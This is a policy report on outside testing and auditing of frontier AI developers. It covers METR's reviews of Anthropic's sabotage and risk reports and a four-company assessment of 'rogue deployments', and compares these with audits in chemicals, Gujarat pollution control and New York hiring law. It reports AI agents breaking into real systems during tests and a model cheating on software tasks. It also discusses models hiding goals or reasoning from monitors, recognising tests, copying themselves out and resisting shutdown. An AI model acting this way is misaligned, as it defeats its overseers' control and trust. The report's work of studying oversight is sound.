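Brundage and colleagues note that testers rarely get more than two to three weeks and often get only days, with a fraction of the developer's computing power and staff. Two to three weeks is enough for a level 1 conclusion about one model, but it leaves little time to work out what caused a surprising or worrying result, especially one found near the end.

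The institute had asked companies about testers with no financial or governance ties to them. OpenAI named both government institutes, METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, but its next answer listed only the government institutes and METR as having no financial ties. (METR had early access to GPT-5.5 but chose not to evaluate it directly.) OpenAI and Google both say that testers' pay never depends on the results. That rules out paying for a favourable result, but a tester may still hope for another contract. In other fields, an auditor's independence comes into question when one client supplies more than 10 or 15 per cent of its fees. Brundage and colleagues think this limit would be hard to keep in an industry with so few leading developers. They suggest that insurers, a pool run by regulators or a levy on the industry could pay instead.

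Refusing a company's money doesn't make a tester fully independent, because an unpaid tester still needs the company's permission to see the next model. A rule against all payment from companies would also leave the work to governments and to charities that can raise the funds.

#### What testers may publish

OpenAI deserves credit for publishing excerpts from its testing contracts, since the contracts are confidential and testers couldn't have published them. Testers may publish research based on their work if they don't use it commercially, reveal no confidential information and get OpenAI's written approval first. Confidential information includes the tester's own work and anything that an unreleased model produced. This applies to each version of a model, so a tester who finds a fault in an early version that is never released would apparently still need approval to publish it after the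 model launches. In another excerpt, the duty of secrecy ends after two years, except for trade secrets. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, so actual contracts may differ.

Testers can repeat their work on the released model and publish the results without asking OpenAI, a protection that a company would find hard to take away. But the public model has its safeguards on, so a tester who found a dangerous ability with them off may be unable to reproduce the finding.

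In its survey answers, OpenAI quoted METR's statement that OpenAI's review had not led METR to change the conclusions or tone of its GPT-5 report. This is reassuring about one report by a careful organisation, but it doesn't show how often testers soften a draft before sending it or decide not to write one.

Google's terms for publishing test findings look the most restrictive. According to its survey answer, it writes a high-level summary and has the final say over what appears, so readers hear about the tests only from Google. Anthropic's testers may publish their own accounts after the company has reviewed them and perhaps removed some passages.

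#### Testing before internal use

Outside testing of GPT-5.5 finished after the model was in wide use inside OpenAI, while Meta's outside tests finished before wide internal use. Whether testing finishes before internal use can matter as much as whether it finishes before release. OpenAI's agents got into the Medicare portal and Hugging Face while the company was running them itself, and tests that end just before a public launch come too late to prevent that kind of incident. OpenAI acknowledged in the survey that internal use itself becomes a risk once a model is very good at hacking, because the model might sabotage research or copy itself out of the company. The institute recommends that OpenAI assess these risks before wide internal use. The delay may have an innocent explanation, since staff often find faults by using a model, and testers would waste their short access on a version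 that was about to change. OpenAI could still ask outsiders to check early for the few abilities that make internal use dangerous, and leave the other tests until later.

#### Changes since June

Three outside organisations tested Anthropic's November models, compared with the one listed for Opus 4.7. METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in partnership with Anthropic and published its report on 22 September.

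OpenAI's terms may change because of two accidents in outside tests. OpenAI (2026) announced on 4 August that its models had reached the public internet and acted on real systems while two partners were testing them. The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately turned on internet access so that the model could find its own tools, but hadn't told the model exactly how it could use the connection. Irregular had meant to keep its test offline but set it up wrongly. The name of its fictional target happened to match a real web address, and the model broke into the real site.

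OpenAI promised to review how it agrees the scope of outside tests and how it decides on requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. Better isolation would protect the public without hindering testers much. But if the review leads OpenAI to grant fewer of these requests, outsiders will learn less about the most dangerous things its models can do. A useful check in the next system card is whether testers still had a version without safeguards.

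Outside testing is also no longer limited to the period before a release. In its pilot, METR got access to internal models at all four companies without waiting for a launch, and it lists Amazon as another company it has worked with on risk assessments.

### Confidentiality and the case for vetted auditors

Companies have several reasons for keeping outside findings private. OpenAI reviews drafts to protect confidential information and intellectual property and to correct factual errors. Publishing details of a safeguard or the questions in a biological weapons test can be dangerous. Privacy law and export controls restrict who may see some data. Companies also worry that an auditor who works for several competitors could carry ideas from one to another. So the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes its members as using outside assessments "where appropriate" and in a secure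 form, which leaves each company to decide when they are appropriate.

These are good reasons not to publish everything, but a company can still show its secrets to a few trusted people, as Brundage and colleagues argue. When one company considers buying another, specialists often study the target's secrets in a "clean room" without sharing them with colleagues who could exploit them commercially. An AI auditor could likewise work on the company's premises or on computers that the company monitors, or split the job so that no one person sees everything. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have also tried software that hides the company's model from the tester and the tester's questions from the company, though only on small systems that weren't in real use.

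METR has already read a fuller version of an Anthropic safety document than the public one and given its view on whether the redactions were reasonable. In February 2026, it published an outline of how it protects the information that companies give it.

Auditors make mistakes too. In the August accidents, both partners lost control of a model with weakened safeguards, though neither leaked OpenAI's secrets. The more access a company gives auditors, the more such mistakes could harm it. Companies can fairly insist on strict security and on contracts that make an auditor pay for a leak, but small testing organisations may be unable to afford the equipment or the damages.

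Vetting also requires the public to trust the auditor instead of the company. If the company chooses the auditor, sets its terms and can decline to invite it back, the audit gives the public less assurance than it seems to. Brundage and colleagues propose a separate body to inspect auditors and withdraw their credentials, modelled on the American board that oversees the auditors of listed companies.

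None of the reasons for secrecy justifies letting a company approve an auditor's conclusions. OpenAI needs to be able to remove a working jailbreak from a report, but not to stop a tester from writing that it found one or that the company refused it access. A contract could let the company propose cuts and correct errors, send disputes to an arbitrator, and leave the auditor free to publish its overall judgement and the number of passages the company removed.

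## What have outside reviews of AI developers found, and what changed?

METR reviewed three of Anthropic's safety reports between October 2025 and May 2026. Each time it published its objections, described the private material it had seen, and listed the corrections Anthropic had made or planned. It rated an objection minor if it was very unlikely to affect Anthropic's conclusion, significant if it cast real doubt on part of the argument, and critical if it would have made METR reject the conclusion. METR raised no critical issues in the versions it published.

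### The pilot sabotage report, October 2025

Anthropic's pilot report was about sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered nine ways this could happen, including a model poisoning its successors' training data or copying itself out of the company. It concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible.

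According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), a small METR team started work on 20 August 2025 with an unredacted draft of Anthropic's report. Anthropic also shared a critique by its own stress-testing team and data from earlier safety tests. METR then sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions its judgement would depend on, for example that Anthropic had not trained the model to make its written reasoning look harmless. To check the answers, METR asked to interview employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic advertised internally for volunteers and let METR contact other staff privately. METR had completed only one interview when it published, and although that employee's account broadly matched the company's answers, one interview is weak evidence about a whole company. METR also couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing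 power had gone into each new model, and it wasn't allowed to publish the checklist answers.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. They disagreed mainly over whether Opus 4 would have to write down a harmful plan before acting on it. Anthropic argued that the model couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that hiding a goal or recognising a test might be simple enough for the model to do without writing anything, in which case someone reading its reasoning would see nothing wrong. METR still thought this unlikely because Opus 4's abilities were limited.

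The checklist led to the clearest correction in any of the three reviews. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. The correction matters because a model that loses reward for writing suspicious thoughts may learn to stop writing them while still acting on them. Anthropic's staff would then be relying on reasoning that left those thoughts out. The system card for another model, Haiku 4.5, later described how Anthropic had dealt with this pressure.

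Anthropic (2025) confirmed in the pilot report that it had made edits in response to the reviews. METR's count fell from 17 minor and six significant issues in an earlier version of its review to nine minor and three significant issues in the final version. Some of the remaining issues were new, so the drop slightly understates Anthropic's response. Anthropic had the right to check METR's text for confidential information before publication but made no changes.

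METR also recommended that Anthropic put more effort into gathering and documenting incidents, so that a report of none would carry more weight. Nine months later, Anthropic found the intrusions that had occurred during its own tests, but only after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted a search. Anthropic may have improved its records in other ways in the meantime, but METR's advice looks good in hindsight.

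### The Opus 4.6 sabotage report, March 2026

Anthropic (2026) published its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026, after the model's launch. METR's official review began the next day, too late to affect the release decision.

Anthropic promised in its sabotage risk report that outside reviewers would see the hidden text and comment on whether it should stay hidden. METR was able to read five passages withheld from the public, a draft of the internal critique, and answers to more than two dozen questions. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers judged that publishing the passages would do Anthropic some harm without telling the public much about the risk. They thought Anthropic could reveal part of one passage with little harm to itself. They also noticed that a passage hidden to protect intellectual property contained none, although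 it was commercially sensitive. The mislabelling was trivial, but only someone with access to the hidden text could have found it.

METR again agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low but not negligible, and again doubted some of the evidence. Anthropic had relied heavily on artificial scenarios that give a model a chance to misbehave. If the model can tell that a scenario is artificial, its good behaviour there is weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. METR also found bad behaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed or played down. For example, Opus 4.6 cheated on METR's software tasks in 19 runs, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although METR had not set up or checked the two sets of runs in the same way.

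METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. That record is reasonable evidence, but a company can't have it when deciding whether to release a model. It also depends on somebody having looked for incidents, and Anthropic did not find the January intrusion in its own tests until August.

METR sent Anthropic a draft review on 25 February, and Anthropic returned a revised report six days later. METR then published a review of each version. The second review listed six significant issues, down from eight, and nine minor ones, down from 15. For example, Anthropic had based part of its argument on the idea that dangerous goals would come mainly from reinforcement learning. METR objected that they could also come from other stages of training, and withdrew the objection after the revision.

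METR's ratings changed much less than its lists of issues. It rated 15 of Anthropic's claims in both reviews, and only one rating changed, from mostly agreeing to agreeing that Anthropic's training was unlikely to give a model dangerous goals. METR remained uncertain whether Opus 4.6 could hide such goals from Anthropic's tests. Most of the remaining significant issues called for new experiments, which nobody could have run in six days. An easier one to fix was that METR wanted Anthropic to state that its conclusion assumed no other major AI developer was using Claude at scale. The assumption was still missing on 3 March.

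Anthropic also told METR privately that one of its published experiments, which tested whether the model could finish a hidden task without a monitor noticing, had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. METR became slightly less worried about that result and slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected faults. This illustrates the value of private access, because the published result alone would have given readers no reason to doubt it.

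Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it had allowed METR to say publicly that one was under way, so people would at least have noticed if nothing appeared. It intervened only to have METR reword one minor issue that revealed too much about how Anthropic had trained the model. METR (2026) advised readers to use its review of the February version, because that covered the report as METR first received it. Anthropic had not yet updated the public report.

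### The section on automated research, May 2026

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, which is about 100 pages long, assesses the catastrophic risks from the company's AI systems. METR reviewed only the section on automated research, which covers the risk that AI takes over scientific work and speeds it up dangerously. It did not review the sections on chemical and biological weapons.

For this review, METR had an unpublished supplement that included an internal critique, some results from monitoring the pace of AI progress, and the questions from a staff survey. The survey mattered because Opus 4.6 had scored so highly on most of Anthropic's tests of independent work that those tests could no longer measure its limits, so Anthropic relied mainly on the opinions of 16 employees.

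METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but judged that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR based its view largely on other evidence, including its tests of the model and the lack of credible reports that anyone had used it to automate a dangerous field. It would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had relied only on the evidence in the report.

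The survey's most important question was whether modest improvements to the tools around the model could make it a drop-in replacement for an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", which meant a chance below 50 per cent. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40 per cent, which is not very low, they would all have chosen "unlikely", and Anthropic could have reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold.

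Five of the 16 survey participants did not choose the reassuring answer at first. Three thought the replacement the survey asked about was likely, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic asked these five to clarify their answers but did not follow up with the other 11. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR thought that employees might feel pressure to give a safer answer in a conversation, although the summaries it read gave it no reason to think that Anthropic had pushed anyone. The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers, since it presented the survey as a main input for ruling out the higher risk level and asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see".

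METR also distrusted the answers because its earlier randomised trials of AI's effect on software developers had found that people judge such effects poorly. It objected to the structure of the argument as well. Anthropic had concentrated on whether AI could fully automate research, but AI that ran every experiment while humans chose the direction could still make progress much faster. Anthropic had considered this possibility, since it monitored the pace of progress and its safety framework counted a doubling of that pace as dangerous, but METR complained that the overall argument did not address it.

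METR again published an original review and an updated one. During the review, Anthropic told METR that one of the five employees had never directly answered the question, so METR asked for a more accurate summary saying that 15 people thought the chance was below 50 per cent and one had not answered directly. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to correct the miscount, and the updated review drops that objection and one about the missing word "modest". It keeps four significant issues and the same verdict. METR had sent Anthropic its list of disagreements on 25 March, and by 27 April it expected only these two changes of wording.

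Anthropic may have seen little point in repeating the survey because it already had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which METR's review did not cover. By the time METR published its criticism, the evidence was therefore about a model that was no longer Anthropic's strongest.

Anthropic could have vetoed this review too, but it let METR publish the full text. That is to its credit, because METR's verdict was unflattering. The veto is still a problem, because METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion in all three reviews, and nobody yet knows whether Anthropic would allow a review that rejected its conclusion. METR wants future agreements to let companies remove only sensitive information.

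### Four companies in one assessment

For its Frontier Risk Report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR could test the companies' internal models and read their unedited reasoning. It studied the danger of what it called a "rogue deployment", in which agents would run without anyone's knowledge or permission.

METR grouped the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that could survive determined attempts to stop it. METR expected that to change substantially within months.

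None of the companies had the right to approve this report, which was an improvement on the terms of the Anthropic reviews. They received a courtesy draft a week before publication, and METR made small changes for accuracy or to add information. However, METR acknowledged several concessions:

- A company could leave the pilot without anyone announcing it, at any point before it approved the use of its private information.
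- Companies could remove or anonymise private information about themselves, and METR mentioned this only if it thought the removal highly relevant to its conclusions.
- METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on its main assessment.
- METR tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies.

METR explained that its work depends on good relationships with the companies, and it stands by its conclusions. The concessions may have been necessary to get four competitors to take part, but they limit what readers can learn. If a fifth company had joined, disliked its private report and left, the public would see the same four names. A hospital choosing between the four companies' products would also struggle to tell which company had the weakest controls, although METR may have a good idea.

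A contract that gives a reviewer more independence doesn't necessarily lead to more pointed criticism. METR criticised Anthropic's claims one by one in reviews where the company held a veto. No company held a veto in the four-company report, but METR's published conclusions there were mostly about the companies as a group.

METR's summary doesn't mention any promises by the four companies to change their safeguards. The companies may have acted on their private reports, but outsiders can't tell. METR has since run the repeat review that it had tentatively planned for late 2026.

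### The August 2026 risk report

Anthropic published another Risk Report in August 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that such reports assess risk and also give the company's reasons for continuing to develop and release models.

In April, Anthropic changed its safety framework to let its Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the choice of reviewers. The trustees can also appoint members of the company's board. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary in the newsletter thezvi, the trust had not requested a review of the August report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports the same and puts outside review first among the things that would settle the doubts it raises about the report.

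Anthropic's own rules probably did not require a review. Under its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force from 8 July, Anthropic aims to have independent outsiders review its Risk Reports. It promises a review by at least one "disinterested" expert for models that could replace all its researchers or double the pace of AI progress. The Next Web reports that Anthropic put the speed-up in its own research at less than double. Anthropic itself judges whether a model has reached this threshold, and so helps decide whether an outsider must check its work, even though METR found in May that the company's evidence on automated research was inadequate.

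An outside review would have been especially useful in August because the report covers a model that the public can't test. thezvi writes that Anthropic disclosed a model, intended only for internal use, that is somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5.

Anthropic included a review written by its own model, Claude, and thezvi shared a concern it raised about the company's safety tests. But a review by one of a company's own models can do little to settle doubts about whether those models are trustworthy.

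The trustees may have had good reasons not to ask for a review. METR needed about two months to review one section of the February report, and the August report runs to 186 pages, so a full review might have arrived after Anthropic had moved on to newer models. METR's investigation of the test intrusions was also going to provide outside scrutiny. Rep. Casar's office wrote to Anthropic to ask whether it would hold off on comparable training runs or deployments until METR had finished. A review that a company waits for could affect what it does next, whereas METR's earlier reviews came too late to affect the release of the models they covered.

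### Which reviews changed something

METR's counts of its own objections allow a rough comparison of the three Anthropic reviews.

| Report | Significant issues, first to last review | Minor issues, first to last review | Main correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October 2025 | 6 to 3 | 17 to 9 | A mistaken answer about training |
| Opus 4.6, March 2026 | 8 to 6 | 15 to 9 | Gaps in the argument |
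| Automated research, May 2026 | 5 to 4 | 4 to 3 | A miscounted survey answer and a missing word |

The pilot is the strongest evidence that a review caused a change. A question from METR led Anthropic to investigate and find that its first answer was wrong, and both organisations confirm that edits followed. The Opus 4.6 review also had a clear effect, since Anthropic revised its report within a week of receiving METR's draft and METR could list which objections the revision had removed. In the automated research review, the corrections were small and did not fix the weakness that led to METR's verdict.

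Timing may explain part of the difference. METR saw the pilot report about ten weeks before Anthropic published it, when changing the text was easy. It reviewed the two 2026 reports after they were public, when every correction meant admitting that the published version was wrong. Three cases are too few to be sure, and METR may also have become stricter about evidence as the models became more capable.

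Nearly all these changes were to documents. Anthropic suggested after the pilot that it would take steps to avoid unnecessary pressure on its models' written reasoning. thezvi nevertheless lists among the August disclosures that Anthropic had exposed its models' reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot". The exposure may have been accidental, and Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing it, but the problem evidently continued after METR asked about it in 2025. In October 2026 METR reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents, and OpenAI later extended that monitoring.

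The public record of the four-company assessment shows only that a review took place. The assessment gave readers a better picture of the risk, but no individual company has to answer for a finding that METR attributes to the group. For the August report, the trust had the power to request an outside review but, according to both published accounts, had not used it.

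## What do audits and voluntary programmes achieve in other fields?

METR's reviews mostly changed Anthropic's documents, and such reviews are too new for anyone to have measured their effect on companies' conduct. Other industries have a longer record. American chemical companies have run a voluntary programme since 1989, and factories in one Indian state have had compulsory pollution audits since 1996, so researchers have been able to measure how pollution changed. New York City has required audits of hiring software since 2023, and the European Union requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms.

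### A voluntary programme for chemical companies

The American chemical industry's trade association created Responsible Care in October 1989, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people and public opinion had turned against the whole industry. Every member of the association had to adopt the programme, whose codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", which a company could satisfy by using less paper in its offices. Chief executives signed a yearly self-assessment that no outsider had to check. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

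Supporters thought the programme could work without penalties, because executives would embarrass poor performers in meetings and companies would copy each other's best methods. Sceptics expected poor performers to join for the reputation and then do little. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested both predictions on 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms. Since 1987, American law had required sizeable plants to report their emissions of toxic chemicals, whether or not they belonged to the association. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its danger, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with their estimate of what a plant of its size and type would normally emit.

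The companies that joined were dirtier than similar companies that stayed out, and they improved more slowly between 1990 and 1996. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant in a stricter analysis that allowed for fixed differences between companies, so King and Lenox are cautious about claiming that the programme did harm. They are more confident that it did not speed up members' improvement. They also warn that members may have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier than they were.

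The industry's toxic emissions, weighted by danger, fell by nearly half over the period, so many members could truthfully have reported cutting their pollution after joining Responsible Care. Only the comparison with non-members shows that joining probably wasn't the reason.

Later research on pollution is less favourable to the programme. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to correct for companies choosing whether to join. They estimated that members' plants polluted 15.9 per cent more than equivalent plants owned by non-members. The average plant in their sample cut pollution by 4 per cent a year, so the difference equals roughly four years of progress.

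Responsible Care did seem to prevent accidents. In a companion study, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69 per cent. A different statistical method gave only 0.66 per 100 plants, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Even the smaller estimate implies savings of $180 million a year.

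A likely explanation is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own staff, while emissions mostly harm the neighbours. A voluntary programme can help companies do something that is already in their interest. If the same is true of AI, voluntary programmes should work better against the theft of a model than against harm to people who never used the model. AI bug bounties fit that pattern, since their rules favour reports about the company's own property and customers.

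#### Adding an outside certificate

The association made outside certification compulsory from 2005, which should have answered the complaint that nobody checked. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' plants with other chemical plants before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no statistically significant effect on emissions. Certification may have improved safety or record-keeping, but this is a poor result for a programme that was supposed to reduce pollution.

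King later argued in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes discipline their members through pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and that they also need clear and impartial checks. He cites a federal report that credits his and Lenox's research with helping Responsible Care achieve its promise. At least for pollution, that is hard to reconcile with Vidovic and colleagues' findings.

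Nuclear power is the more encouraging case. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American industry's safety body, twice passed its assessment of a member to the government regulator, which carried out its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox point out that the nuclear industry had fewer companies and less competition than the chemical industry, as well as a regulator that could act. Frontier AI also has few companies, but they compete fiercely, and a company that spends months on safety can lose customers to one that doesn't.

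AI companies' safety frameworks are much like the Responsible Care codes. Each company sets its own limits, decides how to meet them and reports on its own progress. But an outsider can't repeat King and Lenox's study with AI companies, because no law makes every developer report the same harms in the same units. King and Lenox themselves thought a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries.

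### Changing who hires the auditor

The Gujarat experiment is the best evidence on whether better terms for auditors lead to better conduct, because the researchers changed those terms at randomly chosen factories and left them unchanged at the rest.

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India, ordered highly polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

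The rules were strict on paper. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years and could not audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed a false report. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while taking all the required samples at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking them. The regulator did not act on the reports because it thought them too unreliable, and the industry had gone to court to abolish the audits because of this inaction.

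Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities. About half kept the ordinary system. For the rest, the researchers changed four features for the audits of 2009 and 2010:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
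2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover real measurements and leave a modest profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the engineers' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter earned 35,000.

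Near the end of the second year, the engineers also rechecked a sample of the plants under the ordinary system, without telling the plants' auditors that this might happen. This let the researchers compare auditors' reports with a second team's measurements under both sets of rules.

#### False reports

The legal limit for particulates (soot and dust) was 150 milligrams per cubic metre of chimney gas. Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met it, but when the engineers returned, 59 per cent of their readings were above it. The auditors' readings also clustered just under the limit, between 75 and 100 per cent of it. A reading in that range makes a plant compliant without looking suspiciously low, and an auditor can report one without measuring anything.

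| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Particulate readings that auditors put just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings that engineers found just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, but some false reporting continued. Auditors at the reformed plants still reported far more readings just under the limit than the engineers did.

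Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. Duflo and colleagues compared each of these firms with itself, since the reformed system paid more and might have attracted better auditors. A firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at the reformed plants, so the same firm reported more truthfully when the plant no longer hired it and someone might check its work.

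The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Duflo and colleagues argue that each change depends on the others. An auditor could take a higher fee and still report false readings if no one rechecked them. Rechecks would do little if plants still chose their auditors, since a reputation for leniency would still bring in work. Random assignment would fail if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking samples. The pollution levels that auditors reported rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. This evidence is weaker than the main result, because the bonus started for all the reformed plants at the same time.

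#### Pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups, including plants that had never submitted an audit. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower in the reformed group. Nearly all the improvement was in wastewater, and air pollution did not clearly change.

The reduction came from the worst polluters. The share of readings within the limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator enforced the limits. When its own inspectors found a plant polluting at less than one and a half times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the electricity in under 10 per cent of cases. Above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70 per cent. An honest report was therefore much riskier for the dirtiest plants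 than for those slightly over the limit.

A few very dirty plants in the ordinary group make the average effect look larger. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1 per cent of readings, the estimated fall in pollution shrank from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. They think the extreme readings are genuine, because those plants had long records of violations. They estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, but call these figures tentative. The experiment also ran for only two years, and the engineers might have begun colluding with the auditors they checked had it run longer.

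#### What AI could borrow from Gujarat

An AI company, like a plant in Gujarat, usually chooses its evaluator and can decline to invite it back. This doesn't mean that AI evaluators invent results, since the Gujarat auditors competed on price and had little reputation to protect, whereas METR has published unflattering judgements of the companies it depends on for access. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors have more reason to protect their reputations in a market with only a few of them, but add that recent American history suggests this isn't enough without a regulator's oversight.

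Paying evaluators from a central pool is the easiest change to copy in principle, and it would replace the mixture of fees, free model use and charitable money that now supports AI evaluators. Random assignment is harder because few organisations can test the most capable models, and an evaluator may need months to understand how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in fields where a client's business is hard to learn. An AI company might draw one of four or five qualified evaluators by lot and keep it for three years, with no right to drop it after a bad report. As milder measures, Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms that stop companies shopping for favourable auditors, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the AI industry.

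Rechecking could work better for AI than it did for factories. A plant's output changes from day to day, so the engineers could never measure exactly what the auditor had measured. A company can store a model, and a second team can run the same tests on the same version. This would take company staff time and computing power, but the second team could limit itself to a fifth of the tests, as in Gujarat.

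The accuracy bonus doesn't yet carry over to AI. It worked because a laboratory can measure particulates, and two honest teams should get similar numbers. AI safety has no unit for the risk that a model sabotages its developer. Anthropic and METR both called that risk "very low", and no instrument could have shown whose estimate was closer. Narrower questions have checkable answers, such as how often a particular jailbreak works against a particular version. Evaluators could earn a bonus for accuracy on those, although this might tempt them to neglect more important questions.

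Test results can be misleading if a factory or AI model behaves better during a test than at other times. Auditors in Gujarat agreed their visits in advance, so a plant could run its filters that day and turn them off afterwards. An AI model that recognises a test may also behave better during it, even if nobody at the company intends this. Unannounced visits address the problem in factories, but AI tests would have to be hard to tell apart from ordinary use.

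### When the company decides whether the law applies

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023 and was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Mayuga (2025), then head of the city agency that enforces it, told a city council committee that employers may not use such software unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. The employer must hire an independent auditor, post the audit results on its website and tell applicants that it uses the software.

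The audit compares how the tool treats people of different sexes and races. If software passes 50 per cent of men and 35 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. Under a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 may indicate discrimination and deserves investigation. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can post a ratio of 0.4 and still comply.

Wright and colleagues (*Null Compliance*, 2024) had 155 students look for audits and notices at 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. The students found audits at 18 employers (5 per cent) and notices at 13 (3 per cent).

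These figures do not mean that 95 per cent of the employers broke the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their software is covered. The law applies only if the tool's output is the sole basis for a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or is used to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. A shop that gives a program's score more weight than anything else when assessing applicants needs an audit, but a shop that uses the same program and gives the score and the interview equal weight does not. Someone looking at the second shop's website has no way to know that it doesn't need one.

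Wright and colleagues list other reasons for a missing audit. The employer may not use hiring software, may never have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have sent its notice to applicants by email, which the law allows, or posted its audit on an obscure page. Or it may have had an audit done and decided that publishing the result was too risky. Some of these are breaches and others are legal, but outsiders can't tell them apart. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", and conclude that researchers can measure how many employers comply but not how many break the law.

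An employer with a bad audit result has a strong reason not to publish it. A fine of up to $1,500 a day comes to at most $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case could cost much more, and a published audit could help someone bring one. Nearly all the audits that the students found reported ratios above 0.8. The published audits are not enough to tell whether hiring software is mostly fair or whether employers with worse results did not publish them.

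#### The state comptroller's check

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

A New York City agency checked 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found 17, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, published by a software vendor. As in the Gujarat rechecks, though on a smaller scale, a second team repeated the first team's work, and the gap is just as embarrassing. But the comptroller's staff also relied partly on what the companies had chosen to publish, so some of the 17 may have innocent explanations.

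The agency relied on complaints and had received two. When the comptroller's staff tested the city's helpline, only three of 12 calls reached the right place. Better call handling would help, but the bigger problem is that applicants can't complain about software they don't know about. The comptroller's press release, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), acknowledges that the agency found it hardest to identify breaches when employers disclosed nothing.

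DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the agency has agreed to adopt most of the recommendations. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how automated hiring tools affect employees. Even with these steps, employers can still decide that Local Law 144 doesn't apply to them.

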